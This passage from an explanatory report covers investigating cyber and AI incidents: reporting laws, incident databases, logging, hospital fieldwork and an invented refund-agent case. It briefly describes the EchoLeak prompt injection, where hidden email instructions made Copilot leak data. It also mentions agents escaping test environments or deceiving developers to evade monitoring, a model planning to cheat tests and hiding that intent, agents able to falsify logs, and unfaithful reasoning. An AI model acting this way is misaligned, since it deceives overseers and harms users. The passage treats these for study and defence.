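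Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that lawyers go further to protect this argument. They often tell the forensic firm not to recommend improvements, because security advice looks like ordinary business. They restrict direct contact between the firm and the client's staff, and limit who can read the conclusions. Some ask the firm not to write a report at all. As a result, the engineers responsible for preventing another attack may never see the best account of what happened.

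Capital One's experience gave lawyers more reason for caution. In June 2020 a federal court let people suing the bank see its forensic analysis, CIO Dive reports. The bank already had a contract with the forensic firm for similar work, and it had given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. The court took this as evidence that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. Companies have to share findings in roughly this way to learn from an incident, but doing so makes it harder to keep the findings out of court.

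The lawyers have reason to be cautious. Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million to settle customers' claims, and staff who expect a plaintiff to read their words will be less frank. But people whose data the bank lost also need evidence of what it did. A rule like the American one for air crash investigations could protect a forensic firm's analysis and recommendations, whether or not a lawyer hired the firm, and still let the court see the logs and other records.

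### A national investigator

Transport has public investigators who are independent of the company involved. In 2021 Harvard's Belfer Center held a workshop where dozens of experts discussed whether cybersecurity could borrow from aviation. The resulting report by Robert Knake, Adam Shostack and Tarah Wheeler, *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, recommended separating fact-finding from fault-finding, creating a way to report near misses, and having investigators establish whether security products had worked as their makers claimed.

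Aviation is an imperfect model. A crash is public and investigators can usually collect the wreckage, whereas a company may be the only one that knows it had an intruder. Attackers can also read the investigator's report. But the comparison is useful for the problem Patterson's interviews reveal, because a public investigator does not need the security team to criticise its own managers.

President Biden had already ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its members were government officials and experts from private companies, who did this work alongside their regular jobs. The board could ask for documents and interviews but could not compel anyone to provide them, and its recommendations were not binding. It published three reports:

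- In July 2022 it reported on a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a vast number of programs. It warned that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.
- In August 2023 it described how Lapsus$ and similar groups had broken into well-defended companies with simple methods. It recommended replacing login codes sent by text message, because attackers could persuade or bribe phone company staff to transfer a victim's number.
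- In April 2024 it examined how hackers linked to China had read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service the year before. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture needed an overhaul.

The Microsoft report is the best argument for an outside investigator. The hackers had used a stolen cryptographic key, and in September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how they had probably obtained it. The company later realised that it had no evidence for a central part of this explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show how the key was stolen. Without the board, other companies might have gone on learning from an explanation that Microsoft itself no longer supported.

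The board also had serious weaknesses. Biden had ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies hid malicious code in a widely used program, but it reviewed Log4j instead and never produced a report on SolarWinds. Members from industry could face conflicts of interest, and the board's deputy chair, a Google executive, withdrew from the review of Microsoft. Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, but a company with more to hide might have refused.

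In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, and had not published any findings. Later that year, a group of Democratic senators asked the department to restore the board. An independent agency established by Congress, like the one that investigates air crashes, would have been much harder to disband.

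Other governments have created similar bodies. Australia's Cyber Security Act of 2024 provides for a review board that may not assign blame and can demand documents from an organisation that has refused a voluntary request. A European Union law that took effect in February 2025 lets the EU's cybersecurity agency review major incidents at the request of the European Commission or a network of national authorities. The Australian board has the stronger design on paper, because companies with the most to hide will share the least with an investigator that relies on voluntary cooperation. People proposing an investigator for AI incidents also have to decide whether it should be able to demand documents.

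### Learning before the incident is over

These reviews take months, but an attacker may change methods in days. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has revised its advice accordingly. The 2012 version of its guide to incident response, SP 800-61, treated learning as the last phase of an incident and suggested a meeting within several days of its end. It listed questions for the meeting, such as what happened and when, and whether staff followed the written procedures.

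Revision 3, published in April 2025, says that incidents are now more frequent and damaging and that recovery often takes weeks or months. It therefore advises organisations to share lessons as soon as they identify them, without waiting for recovery to finish. Improvement, previously the final phase, is now continuous and draws on everything from risk assessment to recovery.

This advice is sensible and close to what Woods calls "plan and revise". It does not fix shallow reviews, because the new guide includes little on how to interview people or trace causes. A team that was too busy to meet once after an attack also may not have time to learn throughout it.

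Replanning during an attack is also riskier than on a drilling rig. If responders block one stolen account before they know how many the intruder controls, the intruder may switch to another and become harder to detect. If they wait to find out, they may lose more data. They have to act on partial information and revise their plan when the intruder reacts.

The owner of a security lesson also has to review it when attackers change their methods. Many companies added text-message codes because attackers were stealing passwords, and groups like Lapsus$ then went after the codes. A year without incidents is an even weaker reason to drop a defence in security than in safety, since attackers may be avoiding it because it works.

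### When a published lesson helps the attacker

Other organisations can learn from an attack only if somebody tells them about it. Contracts usually require suppliers to report incidents to their customers, but practitioners told Patterson and colleagues that they sometimes learned of incidents from the press. One official or manager who dealt with suppliers got better results by responding supportively when suppliers reported something. Some practitioners passed lessons to regulators after removing identifying details, though this was not widespread.

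Publishing a description of a weakness can show attackers how to use it, a risk that aviation investigators rarely face. Suppose 1,000 companies share a flaw, and attackers who know little about it break into ten of them (1%) each month. After a detailed public account, they break into 5% of the companies that still have the flaw each month, starting with 50 in the first month. If 900 companies repair the flaw by the end of that month, there will be about five break-ins a month from then on. After nine months, the total will be the same as if nobody had published anything, and after that it will be lower. If only half of the companies repair the flaw, there will be 25 break-ins a month, which is still more than the ten there would have been without publication.

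The example is invented, and secrecy looks worse if attackers already know about the flaw. But the example shows why the speed of repair matters so much. Security researchers commonly report a flaw privately to the software maker and give the maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to release a repair before they publish the details. This works less well for software like Log4j, because many companies did not know which of their programs contained it.

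Organisational lessons are usually safer to publish early. An attacker gains little from learning that a bank's board did not hear directly from its CISO, but another bank can check its own reporting lines the same day. Executives and their lawyers also have the most reason to withhold these lessons, so a claim that publication would help attackers deserves more scrutiny when the withheld material concerns management.

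## What gets recorded when an AI system fails?

Most public records of AI failures are as incomplete as Equifax's statement about its website. They may establish that a chatbot abused a student or an automated car hit a pedestrian, but an investigator could rarely use them to work out why.

### What counts as an incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident and finds that they disagree about near misses. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reports, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) calls an event an incident only if harm occurred, and uses "hazard" for events that could have led to harm.

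The laws cover a narrower set of incidents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers a "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) and covers a "critical safety incident". An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set thresholds such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the final version uses California's definition.

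| | Do near misses count? | Who must report | How fast | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Yes | Nobody, but anyone may | No deadline | Voluntary |
| OECD | Only as hazards | Nobody | No deadline | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
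| California, SB 53 | Only some cases of deception by a model | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Frontier developers | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 73 applies to the providers of these systems, so they will probably have little to report before the new dates. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced the 72-hour limit when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its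 starting date.

California's definition leaves a large gap. If an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and into another company's servers but injures nobody, the incident does not meet the clause on loss of control, which requires death or bodily injury. It could still count if the agent had deceived its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

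In October 2026, three American agencies published voluntary practices that would cover this case. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. A control incident need not cause harm, and the agencies define near misses separately. The control incident definition excludes agents that follow an attacker's instructions, although the operator could learn just as much from those cases.

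The reports these laws require also differ in how much they would help an investigator. A report under SB 53 must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, but it need not give a cause. On the European Commission's draft form, the provider states what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the full explanation to a final report. Providers must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes.

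The European approach is much better on this point, but the reports go to the authorities, not the public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The Forum represents AI developers, who have an interest in longer deadlines, but the warning is reasonable. A short first report followed by a fuller one would largely address this concern.

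### What the press covers and misses

Until more of these duties apply, most public information about AI incidents comes from journalists. The AIID relies mainly on press coverage, and the OECD's monitor collects news reports, mostly automatically. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined these two sources with a third database and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016.

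These databases are useful for finding out that a kind of failure has happened before, but much less useful for finding its causes. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. A newspaper can quote the reply, but an investigator would also need to know which version of the model produced it, what instructions Google had given it and whether its safety filters had recently changed.

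Of the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) dated 2019 to 2026, 398 have records that name only individuals or generic actors, which leaves no identifiable company to ask about the failure. The labels can also be misleading. In one incident, the AIID lists hackers who exploited Meta's AI system as "deployers" of that system, alongside Meta.

The press also tends to miss failures that a company fixes quietly or that nobody recognises as involving AI. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, give the example of 5 August 2024, when Japanese and American share prices plunged. The International Monetary Fund linked the plunge to algorithmic trading, but the AI incident database does not list the event. It belongs there only if the trading programs count as AI, which an outsider can hardly judge.

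As with confidential reports in aviation, a rise in the number of entries does not show that failures have become more common. Journalists may have become more interested in AI, or more people may be using it. It is also unclear whether a chatbot that gives the same harmful answer to a thousand people should count as one incident or a thousand.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. Their filings could therefore fill some of the gaps in press coverage. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence) tests whether they do.

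They were able to match 307 of the 1,389 AIID incidents to 21 listed American companies. Alphabet and Meta accounted for more than half of them. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident and recorded the most specific disclosure they found:

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable account of the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
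| A related lawsuit or investigation, but not the incident itself | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only seven incidents therefore led to a specific disclosure, and most of those involved large losses or legal trouble. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million when it closed a business that used an algorithm to help buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors led to a specific disclosure.

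The exact number is slightly uncertain because a second coder classified all three legal cases differently. But when Chincholikar and Chawla had the full filings read for 40 incidents that seemed undisclosed, they found no missed disclosures. They stress that the companies may have had no duty to disclose these events, since many would not matter to investors.

Allmendinger and colleagues studied a larger set of 1,901 incidents and applied a looser test, whether companies had disclosed the type of risk at all. For half of the incidents, companies had not disclosed it before or afterwards. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk behind Gemini's message to the student, but not the type behind a change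 to Google's search algorithms that same month, which cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

AI models did most of the coding for that study, although they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. The two studies had similar findings. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) argues for using securities rules to obtain incident reports, as regulators already do for cyberattacks. That would give investors more facts sooner, but it would help safety investigators less, because a company can tell investors how much a failure cost without explaining which engineering or management decisions led to it.

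### What companies record internally

Internal records can be much more detailed. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's incident database, where engineers record causes, repairs and their discussions. The study covered June 2020 to February 2024.

Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, and automated monitors detected the rest. For Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. Part of the reason is that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Microsoft had also adapted many of its monitors from other services, and these were better at measuring delays and failed requests than at recognising bad answers. The monitors for AI services also raised more false alarms, 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

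These figures come from one company and predate most of today's AI agents, so the current percentage could be quite different. They also leave out failures that neither people nor monitors noticed. Even so, a company that relies only on automated alerts will probably miss many incidents, so customers need an easy way to report them.

Repairs can also destroy evidence that investigators need. Bugs in the code caused 21.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in depth, but only 7.6% of the repairs were changes to the code. Engineers often went back to an earlier version because this restored the service quickly. That is usually right for customers, but somebody has to save the faulty version first so that investigators can examine it.

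### The gaps that researchers and NIST identified

Sidhu and colleagues identify unsolved problems at every stage from defining an incident to analysing it:

- **Definitions.** There is no agreement on whether near misses count or on when an incident begins and ends.
- **Classification.** Some schemes sort incidents by cause and others by harm. The AIID hosts several, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.
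- **Monitoring.** The AI industry has no widely used system for collecting near misses. The signs of a failure may also be scattered among the developer of the model, a cloud provider and the company that built the product.
- **Reporting.** Regulators and researchers have not settled whether a report should explain the cause or just identify events that deserve an investigation.
- **Analysis.** Work on finding causes is at an early stage, and there is little on forecasting incidents.

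They also examined the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. About half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. The other developers may have an unpublished one.

NIST, the American standards institute, held a workshop on the subject in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's report on the workshop found that ordinary security tools monitor networks, devices and accounts, and may not detect when an agent follows a malicious instruction hidden in a document. An AI failure is also often harder to reproduce than a web server crash, because an AI system can respond differently to the same input. The original record may therefore be the only evidence investigators have.

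The record of an AI failure may belong to a supplier rather than the organization using the system. A hospital might buy a chatbot from one company, which runs a second company's model on a third company's servers. Workshop participants recommended contracts that require suppliers to report incidents and preserve evidence. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that contracts with AI suppliers may give the customer no right to the supplier's help with an investigation.

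NIST also plans to revise its incident response guide again. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover attacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunctions. The second part is needed more, because security teams already have procedures for attacks, while an AI system can do harm without anyone breaking into it.

Better records will not solve everything. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University told the workshop that the cause of an AI system's behaviour is hard to infer from what people can observe. In her slides, *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), she proposes a mandatory national repository and a channel that removes reporters' identities, as in aviation. These would at least bring in accounts from people who worked on the system and know what changed.

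### What to keep for an investigator

Suppose the warehouse uses an AI agent to assign boxes to shelves, and the agent sends a 30-kilogram box to a high shelf, from which it falls. The guidelines that Sidhu and colleagues propose suggest keeping at least the following:

| Record | What it could reveal about the box |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether this was the version the company had tested |
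| Instructions, including documents the agent read | Whether anyone had told it about the ten-kilogram limit |
| Permissions | Whether it could override the limit without asking a person |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether it looked up the weight, and what answer it got |
| Recent changes to the model, instructions, tools or safeguards | Whether someone had relaxed the limit the week before |
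| Who approved each change, and on what grounds | Whom to interview, and what that person knew |

If a typing error had made the stock database return a weight of 3 kilograms, an investigator would find the wrong weight in the tool calls within minutes. Without a record of those calls, the company might blame the model and replace it, and the next model would make the same mistake. The last two rows are as important because an investigator who has only the transcript will tend to find causes in the agent's behaviour and overlook the managers who set its limits.

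The American agencies' October practices advise developers to preserve the model and its surrounding software to the extent an investigation requires, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga argues for keeping logs where the agent cannot reach them and for much longer than usual. Mitiga sells security services, but the example he cites supports his argument. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 went undetected for 72 days.

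### The cost to privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and an agent that handles email can read messages from people who never agreed to use it. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a day, and one in 100,000 leads to an incident. If the company keeps every conversation for 90 days, a thief who steals the archive will get 90 million conversations, of which an investigator might need about 900.

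Removing names only partly protects people's privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which people recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymised data. Removing more detail protects privacy better but can destroy evidence. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, for example, the investigator may need to know the patient's age, weight and other medicines.

The model versions, permissions and approvals in the table contain little or nothing about users, so a company can keep them for years. It should delete transcripts sooner, strictly control who can read them, and suspend deletion as soon as somebody reports a problem. It could also reasonably keep transcripts longer for agents that can spend money or contact outsiders than for chatbots that only answer questions. With a 30-day limit on transcripts, investigators of the Philadelphia tip could still have found out which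 model sent it and who had given the model internet access, but not what the model had read beforehand.

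## How can failures of AI systems in use be studied qualitatively?

Even complete logs leave out much of what people do around an AI system, such as double-checking its output or persuading a colleague to take an alert seriously. Researchers have learned about this work by watching people and asking them about it, mostly in hospitals.

### The nurses behind two early systems

A team at Duke University developed Sepsis Watch, which estimates whether a patient in the emergency department is developing sepsis, a deadly complication of infection that is treatable but often hard to recognise early. Elish studied how the team developed it in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018). *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes what happened when the hospital began to use it. Nurses on the rapid response team passed its warnings to doctors, who did not always welcome them. One nurse, Dina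 Sarro, said in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she had no good answer when doctors asked why a patient needed attention, because the warning came from an algorithm.

The nurses learned to time their calls to suit the doctors' schedules and to discuss several patients in one call, according to HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*. Elish and Watkins call this repair work, because the nurses were mending working relationships that the system had disrupted, and found that it was often hidden and undervalued. An incident reviewer might learn from a log only that the system gave a correct warning and that a doctor didn't act on it, and would have to ask the nurses how the warning reached the doctor.

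Google's researchers did similar fieldwork in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020). Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for roughly 4.5 million patients who needed eye checks. The researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics where an AI system examined photographs of patients' eyes for damage caused by diabetes. Poor lighting made some photographs blurred or dark, and the system rejected them as ungradable. Under the original protocol, every patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist.

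After seeing this, the researchers changed the protocol (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Eye specialists now looked at the rejected photographs and the patient's records first, which saved some patients an unnecessary journey and a day off work. A test of accuracy on good photographs could not have revealed the problem. The Google team visited the clinics regularly over eight months, so it could learn without waiting for an accident.

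### Fieldwork in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have found the same kind of unplanned work on a larger scale. In 2023 NHS England began a £21 million programme to introduce AI for chest X-rays and scans at 66 hospital trusts. For *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025), Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. The trusts were supposed to start using the tools in December 2023, but only 24 had done so by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025. Staff had to connect the tools to local computer systems, satisfy each trust's own approval process and train colleagues who had little time for it.

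That study covered the preparations. Three of the researchers discussed a later phase, which covered daily use, in Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026). Staff generally liked the tools and valued them as a second pair of eyes. The AI moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. Where the researchers could measure this, it prioritised about 90% of the images that turned out to be highly suspicious for cancer. An incident reviewer would want to start with the other 10%, but many trusts were poorly equipped to monitor the tools' effects. One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt.

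Some of the extra work is waiting or checking. A consultant quoted in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* held back finished reports for a few hours in case the AI added images the consultant had not seen. Doctors who use AI scribes, programs that draft medical notes from a recorded conversation, have to correct the drafts. Physicians interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* said that the notes left out patients' medical history because doctors often don't discuss it during a visit. The scribe had worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that everything important would be said during the visit.

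It is often unclear who is responsible for such an omission. A clinician quoted in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, a study of online accounts, asked whether an error was the doctor's fault for reviewing the note carelessly or the developer's. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which reports interviews with workers in healthcare, finance and management, finds that some remained accountable for outcomes although the AI system now made the decision. These workers have a reason to be careful about what they tell someone investigating a failure, as mechanics are when they fear punishment.

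There is less fieldwork on AI agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) used a questionnaire that resembles Flanagan's critical incident technique. Respondents described what they had wanted to accomplish, what the agent did, what went wrong and how they recovered. In another version, respondents said what they *would* do after a given failure. Those answers are weaker evidence because people are often wrong about how they would behave. A questionnaire also doesn't let researchers ask follow-up questions or see what people have stopped noticing, so it does not replace observation.

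### The causes of an agent's failure, and the evidence for them

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for explaining what an agent did in terms of system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how a developer built the agent, and contextual factors come from the task and surroundings in which someone used it. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task, and they usually result from system or contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to sort behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

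| Factor | How it could contribute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *System* | | |
| Training data and feedback | Users reward agreeable answers over correct ones | Records of the data and of recent changes to it |
| Learning methods | Training reinforces the wrong goal, or the model forgets something important | Training records, and access to the model for tests |
| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions | The instructions are vague or encourage bad behaviour | The prompt in force at the time, and its earlier versions |
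| Scaffolding, the code that connects a model to its tools | A filter misses a malicious instruction | Inputs and outputs of each component |
| *Contextual* | | |
| Task definition | The request is vague or conflicts with other instructions | The user's request |
| Tools | The agent has more access than it needs, or cannot see error messages | Permissions, tool calls, errors, and the tool's state before and after |
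| Information | A document is outdated, false or malicious | Everything the agent read |
| *Cognitive* | | |
| Observation | The agent overlooks something relevant | Written reasoning, outputs and actions, with times |
| Understanding | It misjudges what the information means for the task | The same |
| Decision-making | It picks the wrong goal or a poor way to reach it | The same |
| Action execution | It carries out a sound plan incorrectly | The same, plus the tool's response |

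A coding assistant that adds payments to a website could make any of the cognitive errors. It might overlook existing code, fail to understand that subscribers must be charged monthly, build its own form for card numbers when a safer one was available, or forget to handle failed payments. An investigator would also need to see the user's request to recognise several of these errors, although Ezell and colleagues list requests only as evidence of contextual factors.

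They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but the public record does not show which error Copilot made. It may have mistaken the hidden instructions for a request from the user (a failure of understanding), or identified them as suspicious and followed them anyway (a failure of decision-making). Marking outside text more clearly might fix the first problem but not the second. Investigators would need the email, Copilot's written reasoning and the records of Microsoft's repair to tell which error occurred.

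The framework's biggest omission is management. Ezell and colleagues drew on the US military's accident classification, which was also used in the study of 1,744 pilots' reports. That classification has levels for supervision and the organisation, but their framework has neither. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, because someone had changed its system prompt. An investigator using the framework could correctly code this as a system prompt problem and stop there. xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process, so it is more useful to ask how one person was able to make it.

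The framework is also untested. Ezell and colleagues do not report whether two people would code the same incident the same way. It is still a useful checklist of what to collect if the investigator adds the people who approved the system and those who worked alongside it.

### An invented example: refunds after a policy change

In August 2024 Alibaba ran a randomised experiment on AI in customer service, with 647 workers and 680,676 chats on its shopping site Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that AI made the service faster without materially changing its quality. An average like this can hide mistakes in a particular kind of case. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues mention refund policies that AI systems made up as early as 2022. They want insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling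 a major claim.

The following case is invented. An online shop uses an AI agent that can search the shop's help pages and issue refunds. The shop shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30, but the agent continues to grant refunds under the old rule. It makes 140 wrong refunds averaging £45, or £6,300 in total. The investigator begins with a timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | The returns manager approves the change and emails the customer-service staff |
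| 2 March | The shop publishes a new returns page, but an old help article still says 60 days |
| 2 March | The agent makes the first wrong refund |
| 4 March | A clerk notices a refund for a blender bought 50 days earlier |
| 11 March | An accountant asks why refunds have not fallen, and an engineer switches off the refund tool |

She then interviews people separately, using the critical decision method to go back over the points where someone could have acted differently. The interviews give her information that is not in the transcript. The returns manager thought the agent read only the returns page. The engineer knew it searched the whole help site, but nobody had told him about the new policy. The clerk had assumed the refunds were deliberate, because managers had told staff to be lenient after the last policy change.

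In the transcript, a customer wants to return a kettle bought 45 days ago. The agent searches for the returns period and receives both documents, with the old article first and no dates on either. It writes in its reasoning that the help article allows 60 days and that the customer therefore qualifies. It then calls the refund tool, which pays £35 without checking the date of purchase.

| Contributing factor | Evidence | Place in the framework |
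|---|---|---|
| The old article was still online | Search results | Information |
| Search results had no dates | Scaffolding log | Scaffolding |
| The agent followed the old article although it also had the new page | Transcript | Understanding or decision-making |
| The refund tool accepted purchases of any age | Tool calls | Tools |
| Nobody told the engineer about the change | Interviews | None |
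| The clerk took the refunds for a goodwill policy | Interview | None |

The shop deletes the old article and requires the returns manager to tell the engineer about future changes. The engineer adds an instruction to the system prompt to follow the newer document when two disagree. He also sets the refund tool to reject refunds for purchases more than 30 days old unless a person approves.

In June the shop switches to a newer model. In July the marketing team publishes a page offering 14-day returns on sale goods. The old model had applied the engineer's instruction loosely, but the new one follows it literally. It treats the sale page as the latest rule for all goods and turns away customers who still have two weeks left to return a full-price kettle. The accountant doesn't notice that the shop is giving too few refunds, because she is now watching for too many.

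The instruction was meant to correct the old model's behaviour, so it should have been reviewed when the model changed. The 30-day limit in the refund tool does not depend on the model, but it will be too short once the shop extends its returns period for Christmas. Each lesson therefore needs its own condition for review, as well as an owner and a date. Before switching models, the engineer could also have replayed saved conversations, including some in which the customer should get a refund.

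### Why a transcript is not an interview

The agent's reasoning about the kettle looks like an answer to an interviewer's question, and in some ways it is better. The agent wrote it before making the refund, so hindsight could not have affected it. Written reasoning can reveal a lot. Ezell and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found that one of their models had planned in its reasoning to cheat on a programming test by skipping the checks. But the reasoning may not reflect what drove the output.

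Anthropic's researchers measured how often models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of them and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In most of these cases, someone reading the reasoning would have found a plausible argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that caused it.

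Other tests from 2025 are more encouraging. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. They measured how often a model gave the same answer to both but justified it differently each time. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that when a hint was too complicated for a model to use without working through it, the model almost always showed that work in its written reasoning.

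These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of influence. An investigator can put more trust in the record of a long calculation than in a one-line reason for a simple choice, and the agent's decision about the kettle was a simple choice. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the percentages should not be applied to the newer models. Training can also make such records less reliable. In another OpenAI experiment, penalising a model for writing about cheating taught it to hide its intentions while still cheating.

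Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is of limited help. A fire chief can remember something he did not mention the first time, but a language model normally has only the text of the earlier conversation, so its explanation is another reading of the transcript. Some developers also give customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, and an agent that can write to its own logs could falsify them.

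Investigators of an AI system can run the case again, which is a great advantage, but the result may differ. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, using settings that should always select the most likely next word, and got 80 different answers. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests slightly affects rounding in the model's calculations, which can eventually change a word.

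Agents vary even more, because one different step can change the steps after it. In τ-bench, a 2024 test that includes simulated customer service for a shop, an agent based on GPT-4o completed about 60% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% on all of eight attempts. Today's agents are far more capable, but an investigator still cannot assume that one rerun will reproduce a failure.

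Suppose the shop's investigator reruns the kettle conversation 20 times, using a copy of the refund tool that does not pay out real money. The agent grants the refund 14 times and refuses it six times. If she had run it only once, she would have had a 30% chance of seeing a refusal, and she might have concluded that the fault had gone away. She then removes the old article and runs the conversation another 20 times, and the agent never grants the refund. This difference is much better evidence that the article mattered than the agent's statement that it did.

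Rare failures take more work to reproduce. If an agent fails in one conversation out of 100, the investigator needs about 300 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. She also needs the same model version, instructions and documents, and the developer may have withdrawn that version. Reruns cannot replace the interviews, because they would not reveal why the clerk kept quiet.

### Can language models code the incidents?

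An agent can produce more text in a day than a team of researchers could read in a month, so researchers increasingly use language models for qualitative coding. Sidhu and colleagues cite Mylius (2024), who used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. The models that coded news reports for *Whose Risks Count?* only classified types of risk, which is easier than inferring causes.

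*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identifies 14 types of failure, such as ignoring another agent's information or stopping too early. Experts derived these types by reading transcripts of AI agents working in teams. When the experts applied the list independently, they agreed with a kappa of 0.88. A language model given the definitions and some examples also agreed well with the human coding, with a kappa of 0.77.

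Models were much worse at finding *where* a failure began. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested automated methods on transcripts in which people had marked the agent responsible and its decisive mistake. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Newer models may do better. Picking one decisive step is also a questionable aim, because it assumes the kind of single root cause that Card and others reject.

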